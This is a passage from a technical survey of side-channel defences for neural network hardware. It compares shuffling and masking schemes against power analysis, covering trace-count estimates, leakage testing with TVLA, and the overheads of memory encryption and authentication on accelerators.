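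Shuffling protects large layers better than small ones. One of the test networks has a layer with 768 inputs and 128 neurons, and BlackJack shuffles both the neurons and the weights within each neuron, so a multiplication can take place at any of 98,304 positions. The processor runs at 24 MHz and takes at least seven cycles for each multiplication, which limits an attacker to 35 traces a second. At that rate, an attack that sums over all positions would need 9.8 million traces, or about three days, and an attack on a single position would need nearly 900 years. The sum also contains 128 products of the same input, one per neuron, which the attacker would have to separate. Shuffling a layer of this size is therefore an obstacle to simple CPA, though a far smaller one than the factorial number of possible orders would suggest.

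### Tests too short to find a break

Ganesan and colleagues tested shuffling on 16 weights. Their processor lacked the new circuit, so they prepared random orders in advance and loaded them before each run. CPA still picked wrong weights after 200 traces, and according to a footnote, 1,000 traces made no difference. A larger network rebuilt from wrongly recovered weights was 11.7% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the original.

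For 16 weights, the statistical estimate is 25,600 traces using one position or 1,600 using the sum. Under both this estimate and the factorial claim, an attack with 1,000 traces should fail, so the test can't distinguish between them. Collecting 50,000 traces would have taken less than a minute at the speed that Ganesan and colleagues assume for the attacker.

Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) set up a more demanding test in *ShuffleV*, using a million random inputs for a program that multiplies five inputs by five weights. On an unprotected processor, recovering each weight took 150 to 670 traces. A version of the processor that inserts dummy instructions at random raised this to between 10,000 and 37,000 traces and made the program 37% slower. Because dummy instructions change a run's length, the researchers attacked this version by keeping only traces of similar length, which were mostly aligned,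 and running ordinary CPA on those.

Their own processor, ShuffleV, fetches several instructions into a buffer and executes them in random order, which slows the same program by 13.7%. They conclude that it protects both this program and AES. If the n² rule applied to five shuffled weights, an attacker would need up to about 17,000 traces, so a million inputs are enough for a meaningful test. Even if the defence withstands the attack, the test shows only that this form of CPA fails.

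### Sixteen counters

A circuit that can produce every order of 64 weights needs space to record which ones it has used. BlackJack saves space by dividing the weights into bins, each with its own counter. At each step, the circuit picks a bin at random, outputs its counter's current value, and adds one to the counter. With ten weights and two bins, the counters start at 0 and 5, so the first multiplication always uses weight 0 or weight 5.

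Ganesan and colleagues' area figure of 2.46% is for a design with 16 counters. With 64 weights, each bin holds four, so the number of possible orders is 64!/(4!)¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁷. Their table gives 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ years for this design. Their headline figure of 4 × 10⁷⁸ years is for a design with 64 counters, which would take more area.

The statistical attack also gets easier. The first multiplication always uses one of the 16 weights numbered 0, 4, 8, ..., 60, each in one run out of 16. An attacker who looks only at that moment needs about 16² × 100 = 25,600 traces to recover these weights, instead of 409,600. The running sum starts from zero, so the attack works even on a chip where the sum affects the power but the separate product doesn't.

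Larger layers don't improve this. With 5,760 inputs, the first multiplication in a neuron still has only 16 candidates. Shuffling the neurons too gives 256 combinations for the first multiplication in the layer and raises the estimate to about 6.6 million traces. Later positions mix more candidates, so recovering the remaining weights takes more work.

The bins are a response to the difficulty of storing or generating many permutations in hardware. *A Hardware-Friendly Shuffling Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Attacks for Kyber* (2024), which is about a cipher designed to resist quantum computers, reviews three earlier hardware methods. Two of them load permutations prepared elsewhere, which takes a lot of storage if there are many, and the third generates them on the chip with a resource-intensive circuit.

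### Reading the order from a division

Software usually shuffles with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which starts with an ordered list of numbers and works backwards from the end. At position i, counting from zero, it draws a random number r, computes j = r mod (i + 1) and swaps entries i and j. For a list of four, the first step might draw 10, compute 10 mod 4 = 2 and swap the last entry, entry 3, with entry 2.

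The smallest ARM processors have no circuit for division, so they compute the remainder by repeated shifting and subtracting. The time and power this takes depend on the numbers being divided. The attacker already knows the divisor, because it goes down by one at every step. Ganesan and colleagues narrowed down the possible values of r from the duration of each division, then picked the right one with a classifier trained on recorded power traces. The classifier was correct every time, from a single trace. An attacker who knows every r can retrace the swaps, put the multiplications back in order and run CPA as if there were no shuffling.

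Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, repaired the algorithm for processors without special hardware. For each divisor m, the program stores a secret number s and its inverse s′, chosen so that s·s′ mod m = 1. It draws a second random number r′ and computes

t = (r·s + r′·m) mod m, then j = t·s′ mod m.

With m = 7, r = 11, s = 3, s′ = 5 and r′ = 2, the first step gives 47 mod 7 = 5 and the second gives 25 mod 7 = 4, which equals 11 mod 7, so the shuffle works as before. An attacker may still be able to read the division in the first step, but would learn t instead of j. The second step avoids division by using Blakely's method, which multiplies by doubling, adding and subtracting.

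The repair adds 4% to the running time of ordinary software shuffling for layers of 100 neurons and 0.49% for layers of 1,000. The protected network is 4% to 10% slower than one without shuffling.

The security argument again counts combinations. For a layer of 20 neurons, there are about 2⁴⁵ possible lists of secret numbers, and Puškáč and colleagues estimate that trying them all at one per second would take 2²⁰ years. But in their argument the secret numbers stay the same from run to run, so an attacker can find them one at a time. The algorithm's first step determines which multiplication comes last, using a single secret with eight possible values. For each value, the attacker can work out which input would have come last in every run and apply CPA to that position. Only the right value gives a consistent correlation. The attacker then moves on to the next step. For 20 neurons, this takes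 at most 126 guesses.

This attack is a calculation that works only if the attacker can read t, which the paper's argument allows. Drawing new secret numbers for every run would prevent it, but the program would have to compute their inverses each time.

In the same paper's experiment, the attack did worse than the n² rule predicts. Without protection, a few hundred traces revealed the target weight. Shuffling the network's seven inputs should raise this to roughly 15,000 traces, but Puškáč and colleagues recovered only the weight's sign with 50,000. One possible reason is that they had to search all seven positions, where the power also reflects the running sum. The sum depends on the same input, so wrong candidates can match it better than the right one does. More traces wouldn't remove this error, but a better model of the chip's power consumption might. The trace estimates therefore apply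 to an attacker whose model fits the chip.

Other designers of shuffled networks have also avoided using factorials to measure security. Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate by Brosch and colleagues that attacking a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take 47 million traces, although 15 weights alone can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways.

### Random starting points

The least resource-intensive way to vary the order is to start the usual sequence at a random point. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, did this for the neurons of a network on a reconfigurable chip. It took 16 extra logic blocks in a design of about 8,700. With 1,024 possible starting points, they expected an attack to need about a million (1,024²) times as many traces. They decided against full permutations because of the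 chip area required and because drawing unbiased random numbers can take a variable amount of time.

Against an attacker who looks at one position and knows nothing about the starting point, a random start protects as well as a full permutation, because each neuron still falls on that position in one run out of 1,024. The random start is weaker when the power trace contains hints about the order. Such hints can arise because a processor has to handle each operation's index to fetch the right data, so the index also affects the power. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues studied this for the 16 table look-ups in a round of AES. With a random start, all 16 indices follow from the first, so the attacker can test each of the 16 possible starts against all the hints at once, and even faint hints add up. A full permutation allows 16!, or about 2⁴⁴, orders, and each hint reveals little about the other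 positions.

The number of orders matters here because it determines whether the attacker can combine the hints with little computation. A random start was as easy to attack as no shuffling, both in simulations with little noise and on a real 8-bit microcontroller. A computer could test 1,024 starts as easily as 16, and each trace of Dubey and colleagues' network would contain up to 1,024 hints. Their chip may leak less about the starting point than a microcontroller does, since it only sets an initial memory address and counts up, but they didn't measure this leakage separately.

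The tests by Dubey and colleagues can't settle the question because the network also used masking, a defence that splits each value into random shares, and masking alone could explain the results. With both defences active, two million traces showed no significant leakage in the hidden layers. They also found no significant leakage after converting the traces to frequencies, which can undo the effect of shuffling by discarding the timing of each signal.

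Full permutations can leak in less obvious ways. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that their microcontroller's registers drew slightly different amounts of power. A measurement therefore gave information about which register was in use, and thus which part of the key the chip was processing, even if the attacker ignored the code that handled the permutation. They suggested randomising the choice of physical resources as well as the order of operations. In an accelerator, this would mean assigning multiplications to processing elements at random.

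BlackJack's designers checked their circuit for such leaks with CocoAlma, a tool that examines a circuit's description for data-dependent behaviour, and found none. The check covers only the circuit that generates the order. The processor then copies each index into an ordinary register and uses it to compute a memory address, and a leak during either step would reveal the same information.

### Measuring shuffling in bits per trace

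Separate formulas for single positions and sums don't show what the best possible attacker could do. In 2022, Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues, in *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling*, used mutual information instead, measured in bits per trace. If one trace of the unshuffled chip reveals I bits, an attack on n shuffled operations needs at least about

N ≥ c·n / I

traces, where c is a small constant that depends on the desired success rate. The advantage of shuffling is a factor of n, as for the sum, because a good attacker uses every position. The formula assumes enough noise to hide the order.

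Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that shuffling multiplies the effect of the noise a chip already has. It can't supply that noise itself. On a chip with very little noise, an attacker can read the order of operations from the power trace, so shuffling adds little protection.

Azouaoui and colleagues measured how much this matters on a 32-bit ARM microcontroller. Shuffling four operations did not reduce the information in a trace. Shuffling 16 reduced it by 8%, whereas the formula predicts 94%. If a neural network on the same chip leaked the order of its operations to the same degree, an attack that needs 100 traces without shuffling would need about 109 with 16 weights shuffled, compared with 1,600 in the ideal case.

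The measurement assumes a strong attacker, who first studies the chip while knowing the random orders it uses, then attacks without that knowledge. Someone who buys an identical device may be able to do this. Azouaoui and colleagues accept that shuffling would hinder weaker attackers more, but they consider it risky to rely on this because machine learning has made strong attacks possible with less knowledge of the device.

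Combining shuffling with masking can multiply the benefit. Masking splits each value into d shares. If the chip shuffles n operations on the first shares, then those on the second shares in a new order, and so on, an attacker needs nᵈ times as many traces, because they have to find the right position for every share. If the chip keeps each value's shares together and shuffles them as a group, finding one position is enough and the factor is only n. With 16 operations and eight shares, shuffling each set of shares separately gives a factor of 16⁸, or about 4 billion, under the formula's assumptions. At the leakage measured on the ARM chip, the factor is about 2.

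*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) adds that the combined benefit of masking and shuffling applies only where both are active. A design that masks some stages of a computation and only shuffles the others gets the smaller factor in the unmasked stages. The paper still uses the n² rule for full permutations and repeats the 2012 warning about random starting points.

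### From a small processor to an accelerator

BlackJack and the software methods apply to processors that perform one multiplication at a time. An accelerator with P processing elements performs P at once, so even without shuffling, each power measurement combines the target multiplication with P − 1 others. If they vary independently, the attack takes about P times as many traces as on a single multiplier.

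Suppose an accelerator has 256 processing elements and a layer has 512 by 512 weights. The layer's 262,144 multiplications take 1,024 steps. The parallel hardware by itself multiplies the number of power measurements an attacker needs by 256. Shuffling all the multiplications spreads each one over 1,024 possible moments. This multiplies the number of measurements by another 1,024 if the attacker adds up those moments, or by about a million if the attacker uses only one. Only this additional factor is due to shuffling, so measurements of a shuffled accelerator need to be compared with measurements of an unshuffled accelerator of the same width.

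The factor of 256 also depends on where the attacker measures. A probe on the power supply picks up the whole array, but a small antenna over one corner may pick up only a few processing elements. Randomly assigning multiplications to processing elements helps against such an antenna, because the target multiplication often happens out of its range. If the assignment is fixed and only the order changes, the attacker can choose the right corner once and keep measuring there.

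A layer's schedule can also limit shuffling, because the accelerator can reorder only the weights already in its buffer, unless it also fetches weights from off-chip memory in random order. With a 64-kilobyte buffer and one-byte weights, the layer above arrives in four tiles. If the accelerator shuffles only within each tile, a given multiplication can occur at any of 256 steps instead of 1,024, which reduces the factor for the summed attack to 256.

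### What a formal bound would cover

There is a gap between what researchers can prove about shuffling and what the best attacks achieve, which Azouaoui and colleagues describe as an important open problem. Their formula agrees with simulations of up to six shuffled operations, but those simulations use only one leakage model.

The closest recent mathematics comes from data privacy. *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* (2025) considers n people who each send one randomised message to a trusted shuffler, which passes the messages on in random order. The paper derives how much the shuffled messages reveal about one person's message, and about its position in the shuffled order, as n becomes large. The bound on position holds even if the observer knows everyone's original data. In power analysis, the operations would correspond to the people and the noisy measurements to the messages.

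The comparison fails in two respects. The privacy model assumes that the shuffler reveals nothing about the order, but a chip may leak the order through indices and registers. The observer in the model also sees only one shuffled set of messages, while an attacker can run the same network millions of times. If the noise and the order are fresh in every run, a bound on the information from one run gives a bound for any number of runs, because q runs reveal at most q times the largest amount that a single run can reveal.

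That bound would have to be very small. Dubey and colleagues note that ciphers can change their keys regularly, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect for each key, but a network's weights usually stay the same. At 1,000 runs a second, an attacker collects 86 million traces in a day. To keep the day's total leakage below one bit, each run could reveal at most about 10⁻⁸ bits about the weights. A designer could instead limit the number of runs, or allow more total leakage based on how much a thief needs to make a useful copy.

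## Masking, the side-channel defence with proofs

Nobody has proved a bound for shuffling that matches the best attacks, but masking, the other main defence against power measurement, has had a formal theory since 2003. A masked chip splits each sensitive value into random shares and computes on the shares without recombining them. Its designers can prove that no single wire or small set of wires carries any information about the secret.

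### Two ways to split a value

Suppose a secret 4-bit value is 11, or 1011 in binary. The chip draws a random mask, say 0110, and takes the XOR:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

The two shares are 0110 and 1101. As with a one-time pad, either share alone could belong to any of the 16 possible secrets, but here the chip keeps both shares and computes with them.

Shares can also add up to the secret modulo some number K. With K = 16, a secret of 11 and a random share of 14, the other share is 11 − 14 = −3, which is 13 modulo 16. Again, either share alone could belong to any secret. Cryptographers call the XOR version Boolean masking and the sum version arithmetic masking.

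Arithmetic shares suit a neural network's sums. To add two masked numbers, the chip adds their first shares together and their second shares together, without ever combining the two shares of either number. Boolean shares suit operations on individual bits.

### A proof for one gate

Multiplying two secret bits, a and b, is harder. With a = a₁ ⊕ a₂ and b = b₁ ⊕ b₂, the product is

a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂.

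If the chip adds a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ on their own, the result is a₁·(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁·b. The wire carrying this sum is always 0 when b is 0, but is 1 half the time when b is 1, so it reveals information about b. A safe circuit draws a random bit r, starts from r ⊕ a₁b₁ and adds the other terms one by one. Every intermediate sum then includes r, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a and b are. The final sum and r are the two shares of the product.

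Ishai, Sahai and Wagner defined the matching attacker in 2003. In their probing model, the attacker picks any d wires and reads their exact values. A circuit is secure if, for every choice of d wires, the values have the same joint distribution whatever the secret is. This requires at least d + 1 shares. For the gate above and d = 1, a short enumeration proves security. Each of the four settings of a and b allows eight equally likely combinations of a₁, b₁ and r, and every wire carries 1 equally often in all four settings.

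Parts that pass this check separately can still leak when combined. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) therefore proves a stronger property, strong non-interference, for each building block of a network. Blocks with this property are safe to combine. It requires, among other things, that a block's output shares reveal nothing about its input shares.

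### From exact probes to noisy traces

A power trace gives a real attacker noisy information about every wire, rather than the exact value of one. Prouff and Rivain described this attacker in 2013. In their noisy-leakage model, every intermediate value leaks, but each reading shifts the attacker's beliefs about that value only slightly. A year later, Duc, Dziembowski and Faust proved that security against probes implies security against noisy readings, if there is enough noise.

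A noisy reading can be treated as a small chance of an exact one. Suppose a reading lets the attacker guess a bit correctly 51% of the time. The attacker would do equally well if they received the exact bit 2% of the time and tossed a coin otherwise, since 0.02 + 0.98/2 = 0.51. Noisy readings of a whole circuit are therefore no more useful to the attacker than exact readings of a random 2% of its wires. The proof in the probing model applies whenever at most d wires are read exactly.

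Consider a block of 50 wires with a proof of security against one probe. If each reading lets the attacker guess a wire's value correctly 51% of the time, two or more wires are revealed in 26% of runs, so the readings are far too clear for the proof to offer much protection. If the attacker guesses correctly only 50.01% of the time, two or more wires are revealed in about 1 run in 20,000. The bound adds up over runs, so even then it gives no guarantee after 20,000 traces. More shares reduce the chance per run, provided that there is enough noise to outweigh the effect of the extra wires.

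The attack on two shares shows why noise matters so much. Suppose power rises with the number of ones in the two shares of a bit. If the bit is 0, the shares are equal and contain zero or two ones. If the bit is 1, they contain exactly one. The average is one in both cases, so an attack that compares averages fails. But the power varies more when the bit is 0, and a second-order attack detects this by squaring each trace's deviation from the average.

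If each bit equal to 1 adds 1 to the power and the noise has standard deviation σ, estimating this difference in spread takes about 2σ² times as many traces as attacking the unmasked bit. The factor is about 200 for σ = 10 but small for σ = 1. Like shuffling, masking multiplies the effect of existing noise.

### Ordinary sums leak the sign

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) were the first to mask a neural network in hardware. Their network recognises handwritten digits using only weights of +1 and −1. They split each 8-bit pixel *a* into a random number *r* and the difference *a* − *r*, and sent both through the chip's adders. But the adders use ordinary arithmetic, so *a* − *r* can be negative, and its sign depends on the secret *a*.

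For example, suppose the attacker knows that a pixel is 200, and r is drawn from 0 to 255. If the weight is +1, the second share is 200 − r, which is negative for 55 of the 256 values of r, or 21%. If the weight is −1, the share is r − 200, which is negative 78% of the time. An attacker who can detect the sign bit in the power trace can therefore recover the weight. Arithmetic modulo 256 would remove this bias, because every result from 0 to 255 would be equally likely.

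Dubey and colleagues kept ordinary arithmetic but changed the circuit that computes the sign bit. Its gates reset before each step and produce every result together with its opposite, which should keep power consumption roughly constant. This protection has no security proof and depends on how closely the two halves of the circuit match in the finished chip. In their test, the sign became detectable after 40,000 traces.

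The rest of the design has a weaker point. A first-order attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, and failed with 100,000 when they were on. Dubey and colleagues then confirmed that 100,000 traces were a fair test of first-order security by running a second-order attack on the activation function, which succeeded after about 3,700. On their low-noise test board, an attacker therefore needed only about 18 times as many traces to break two shares as to break the design with the random numbers off.

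Two later designs removed the sign problem instead of hiding it. *BoMaNet* (2020), the first fully masked network, uses XOR shares for everything and builds its adders from masked AND gates. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changes the network so that its sums are modular from the start. It uses the training data to choose a modulus large enough that sums rarely wrap around. Accuracy fell from 99.04% to 98.77% on handwritten digits and from 88.60% to 87.83% on CIFAR-10. An unusual input may push a sum past the modulus and produce a wrong answer, but this doesn't expose the weights.

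### Converting shares for ReLU

ReLU and similar functions need the sign of a sum, which can't be read directly from its arithmetic shares. With K = 16 and the numbers 8 to 15 standing for −8 to −1, the shares 5 and 6 add up to 11, which stands for −5, while the shares 5 and 1 add up to 6. All these shares have a top bit of 0, but the sums have different signs because the sign also depends on the carry from the lower bits.

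The chip must therefore compute the carries bit by bit under masking, which amounts to converting arithmetic shares to Boolean ones. MaskedNet does this with a chain of 19 masked look-up tables, each fed a fresh random bit. The next layer computes sums again, so the chip converts the shares back. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent, in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares*, note that cipher designers face the same problem, because arithmetic and logic are each efficient under masking but alternating between them takes far more resources.

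Choosing the most likely class is a comparison too. To test whether score a exceeds score b without rebuilding either, MaskedNet checks the sign of

(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁).

Each bracket mixes shares of different scores, so neither contains both shares of the same score. The chip can then reuse the masked carry chain to find the sign.

### Glitches and threshold implementations

The proof for the AND gate assumed that each wire carries one value per step. In a real circuit, signals arrive at slightly different times, so a gate can briefly output a wrong value, called a glitch. If r arrives late, the wire meant to carry r ⊕ a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ briefly carries a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ = a₁·b, and the power trace includes that moment.

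One remedy, used in BoMaNet, is to put registers in front of the gates so that all inputs arrive together. Dubey and colleagues also tried packing each masked AND gate into a single look-up table, the basic logic block of a reconfigurable chip. This cut the design's area to about a third, but glitches inside the tables caused a detectable leak after 270,000 traces.

A threshold implementation, which Nikova and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes glitches harmless by design. It splits each bit into three shares and divides the AND into three separate circuits:

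p₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂
p₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃
p₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

Together, p₁, p₂ and p₃ contain all nine products, so p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ = a·b. The circuit for p₁ never receives a₁ or b₁, and each of the other two circuits lacks one share of each input. A circuit that lacks one share of a secret can't reveal that secret, however its signals are timed.

In the matching attacker model, a glitch-extended probe reveals every signal that feeds a wire, back to the last register. A probe on p₁ reveals a₂, a₃, b₂ and b₃, which are independent of a and b. The method also requires the shares of each input to be uniformly random. The three outputs above don't meet this condition, so designers add fresh random bits before the next gate. ModuloNET uses a related method that needs only two shares, plus a random bit and registers at the points where the shares mix.

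### What masking adds to a chip

Lee and colleagues report that a direct threshold implementation of the multiply-and-accumulate circuit raises an accelerator's energy use 37.9 times. The chip in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reduces this to 5.5 times, with 64% more area, by allowing only weights that are powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits, which is easy to do on XOR shares. Lee and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy on two small tasks, detecting irregular heartbeats and detecting epileptic seizures.

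*Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) reports that the masked chip uses 11.5 picojoules per operation, compared with 2.1 without protection. The chip also masks the decryption of its weights. An unmasked decryption circuit would have been an easier target for the attacker than the multipliers.

The choice of shares greatly affects how much hardware and randomness a masked addition needs. ModuloNET (Dubey and colleagues) estimates that a 15-bit adder on XOR shares takes 716 look-up tables and 45 random bits per cycle. With arithmetic shares, masking the addition takes only a second ordinary adder of five to ten tables, and 15 random bits. Converting between the two kinds of shares uses up part of the saving.

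In software, Athanasiou and colleagues masked networks that use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an implied binary point. Each multiplication produces extra digits after the point, so they had to design a way to cut these off without combining the shares.

| Design | Overhead | Security argument | Leakage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.7× look-up tables, 2.3× cycles | No proof; balanced gates for the sign | 100,000 traces |
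| BoMaNet | 5.4× look-up tables, 3% more cycles | Masked gates with registers; no proof of the whole | 2 million traces |
| ModuloNET | 3× look-up tables, almost no extra cycles | Hand proofs of each part, one glitch-extended probe | 2 million traces |
| Athanasiou and colleagues | 2–5× running time | Hand proofs of parts and their combination, one probe | TVLA |
| Maji | 5.5× energy, 1.64× area, 1.4× latency | Threshold implementation | More than 2 million traces |

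The overheads are for different kinds of network and platform, so they can't be used to rank the designs. MaskedNet's abstract reports 2.8 times the latency, but its cycle counts, 7,248 with masking and 3,192 without, give a ratio of 2.3.

### What a leakage test measures

Four of the five designs passed Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), the usual test for masked hardware. MaskedNet's designers used correlation attacks instead. TVLA checks whether power depends on the data at all, without trying to recover a secret:

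1. The tester runs the chip many times, mixing runs on one fixed input with runs on random inputs.
2. At each moment in the trace, the tester compares the average power of the two groups.
3. The tester divides the difference by its expected random variation:

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

Here μ is a group's average, s² its variance and n its number of traces. A value of t beyond ±4.5 counts as a leak. For Maji's unprotected circuit, t passed this threshold after about 1,200 traces, while for the masked one it stayed within ±4.5 for 2 million. Testers also repeat the test with the random numbers switched off, to confirm that their equipment would detect a leak.

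A pass means that any difference was too small to detect with the number of traces recorded. With a million traces in each group, the test detects differences in average power down to about 1/160 of the noise. Smaller differences can go unnoticed. The packed AND gates of Dubey and colleagues, for example, would have passed a test of 200,000 traces. Longer tests quickly become impractical. Recording 2 million traces of BoMaNet took a week, and Dubey and colleagues estimated that 100 million would take about a year. For ModuloNET, they shrank the hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 64 to make testing feasible.

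Crossing the line doesn't always mean danger either. BoMaNet crossed it while loading the image, because power use depended on the pixels, which its threat model doesn't treat as secret. Missing a real leak is a more serious error. Both groups of traces use the same weights, so the test can't detect power use that depends on the weights alone. ModuloNET masks the data but not the weights, and its proofs exclude the circuit that combines the two, so neither the proofs nor the test rules out a leak there. Dubey and colleagues regard this as a problem only in template attacks, where the attacker first studies an identical device, and they exclude such attacks.

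How many traces a masked design should withstand depends on what an attacker could do without a probe. Dubey and colleagues suggest that a few million might suffice for small networks, since attackers can copy those with about as many queries. For a large model that query attacks can't yet copy, the same number would be far too low.

### Proofs by hand and by machine

The proofs for ModuloNET and for the software of Athanasiou and colleagues are written by hand. For a small gate, a computer can produce the proof by listing every wire and every setting of the random bits, as for the AND gate above. Each additional random bit doubles the length of the list, so tools for larger circuits use algebraic shortcuts.

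Dubey and colleagues cited verification tools in 2021 but relied on hand proofs and measurements, noting that no tool could then verify a full cipher. A network repeats a few blocks many times, so checking one block covers a large part of the hardware. The connections between blocks still need a composition argument such as strong non-interference, and a synthesis program can invalidate the proof by rearranging the gates. BoMaNet and ModuloNET switched off such optimisations.

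### Beyond the theorems

All the proofs above cover only a single probe, so they don't cover second-order attacks. Adding shares is the obvious remedy, but Dubey and colleagues warn that several published schemes that did this turned out to have flaws, either in individual gates or in how the gates were combined.

The proofs also assume perfectly random bits. ModuloNET uses 96 random bits per cycle, or up to 35 megabytes to classify one handwritten digit. In practice, a small cipher generates these bits from a short key, so secrecy is no longer perfect and depends on the cipher being secure. An attacker who can stop the generator can disable the masking.

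Shares that are separate in the design can still interact physically. Neighbouring wires influence each other's current, so the power drawn by one share can depend on another. Dubey and colleagues cite experiments in which high temperature, voltage or clock speed exposed such leaks in chips with first-order protection. Puškáč and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Mehta and colleagues reported heat-induced leakage from masked neural networks.

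Masking hides values but leaves the schedule unchanged, so the number of layers and their sizes remain visible in the timing and overall shape of the trace. ModuloNET treats them as public in its threat model.

Floating-point numbers are hard to mask because a value can lose precision when it is split into random shares much larger than itself. In 16-bit arithmetic, splitting 0.01 into 1,000 and −999.99 rounds the second share to −1,000, so the shares sum to zero. Lee and colleagues add that converting between kinds of shares may require too much overhead to be practical in large networks. Most of the designs they survey are small and run on reconfigurable chips.

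Designers have begun to consider larger hardware. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, Google's accelerators for small devices. Lee and colleagues describe a masked chip that computes inside its memory and multiplies with XNOR gates, which need no products between shares. *Double Strike* (2026) presents an attack on a different kind of countermeasure, based on approximate computation.

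Highly parallel accelerators may resist some attackers without masking. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) argues that when many processing elements multiply the same input at once, an attacker can't extract weights from the chip's total power. The argument concerns correlation power analysis, so an attacker who tested combinations of weights together might learn which values are present, though not which element holds each one. The paper still suggests masking against an attacker who places a small antenna over part of the array.

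## Comparing hardware savings at equal security

Overheads are comparable only between defences that protect the same asset against the same attacker at the same security level. Masking can multiply a chip's energy use by five, while BlackJack's shuffling adds about 3% to a processor's power, but an attacker may need only a few thousand traces to defeat shuffling.

### Choosing the level first

Suppose an owner wants at least 32 bits of security per attempt against changes to the weights in off-chip memory. For each candidate defence, the owner looks for a setting that reaches this level, then measures its area, energy, latency, storage and memory traffic on the same accelerator running the same network.

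A 64-bit MAC on every kilobyte meets the security target and increases traffic by 0.8% (8 bytes per 1,024). RADAR adds no traffic, but it can't meet the target at any setting because even a longer signature misses half of all pairs of top-bit flips. Its 1.83% increase in running time therefore can't be compared with the MAC's overhead at equal security.

The polynomial hash reaches the target, and on ResNet-18 it can do so with less storage than RADAR, but it needs a multiplier. In *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026) budget 9,700 gates for a unit that hashes 16 bytes in eight cycles, using 82.4 picojoules. At that rate, checking all of ResNet-18's weights once takes about 60 microjoules, and security rises from one bit to about 111.

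### Why reported overheads don't transfer

The relative overhead of an AES circuit can vary greatly between chips. In the GuardNN prototype on a reconfigurable chip, Hua and colleagues found that each AES core increased the number of look-up tables by 8.2%, and the design needed three cores. For a chip the size of Google's first TPU, a data-centre accelerator, they estimated that the AES engines needed would add 0.3% to the area and 1.8% to the power.

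Lee, Yan and colleagues object in *SecureLoop* (2023) that earlier papers estimated the overhead of encryption only for such large chips. They consider adding three AES-GCM engines to Eyeriss, a low-power research accelerator. AES-GCM is a standard that combines AES in counter mode with a polynomial-hash MAC. The engines' gate count would equal about 35% of the accelerator's.

The amount of data each MAC covers matters as much. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reports a slowdown below 1% with one 8-byte MAC per kilobyte. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of 10.93% in a simulation of the same scheme with one MAC per 64 bytes, which adds 12.5% to the traffic. Both figures can be right, but a newer design looks much better when compared with the second.

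Some reported percentages are easy to misread. The 2026 successor to SeDA, by Xuan and colleagues, reports an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency. That figure matches the drop in extra memory energy from 12.9% to 1.6% on the smaller of their two chips, but total memory energy falls by about 10%. The GuardNN paper gives an average slowdown of 1.05% in its text, while its comparison table gives a factor of 1.05, or a 5% slowdown, for one network.

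Simulation results depend on the simulator's assumptions. In *S2Loop*, published as *SquareLoop*, Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues criticise SecureLoop for assuming that memory always delivers data at full speed, which makes it underestimate latency. Their own predictions came within 7.3% of a detailed circuit implementation. However, their introductory example assumes that a tag is as small as one value, and this affects which design looks better. In the example, one layer writes a 12 by 12 array in 4 by 4 tiles, and the next reads it in 6 by 6 tiles. The chip fetches 48 unneeded values and 24 tags if each tag covers a block of 2 by 4 values, or no unneeded values and 36 tags if each covers 2 by 2. The 2 by 2 blocks have less overhead under the example's assumption, but the ranking reverses with one-byte values and 16-byte tags, where the overhead is 576 bytes for 2 by 2 blocks and 432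 for 2 by 4.

### Sixty-three engines for a terabyte per second

AES works on 16 bytes at a time. A pipelined engine starts a new 16-byte block every cycle, so at 1 GHz it handles 16 GB/s. Memory traffic of 1 TB/s therefore requires 1,000/16 = 62.5, or 63 engines. Xuan and colleagues list the speed, size and energy use of three AES designs, from which the totals follow:

| AES design | Cycles per 16 bytes | Gates per engine | Engines for 1 TB/s | Total gates | Power |
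|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 63 | 5.0 million | 10 W |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 688 | 6.3 million | 12 W |
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 63 million | 48 W |

The small engines suit slow memory, but at high bandwidth the large engine uses the least area and power. With the MAC hardware from SecureLoop's estimate included, the 63 pipelined engines need about 8.8 million gates, more than seven times the logic of Eyeriss.

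Lee and colleagues raise this scaling problem in their survey. GuardNN's figures of 0.3% of chip area and 1.8% of power are for a bandwidth of 34 GB/s. With the same low-power engines, 1 TB/s would take about 9% of that chip's area and half its power. On a modern data-centre chip that draws several hundred watts, 10 W for pipelined engines is a few per cent of the total. Owners who trust memory inside the processor's package don't need the engines.

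### How far the overhead has fallen

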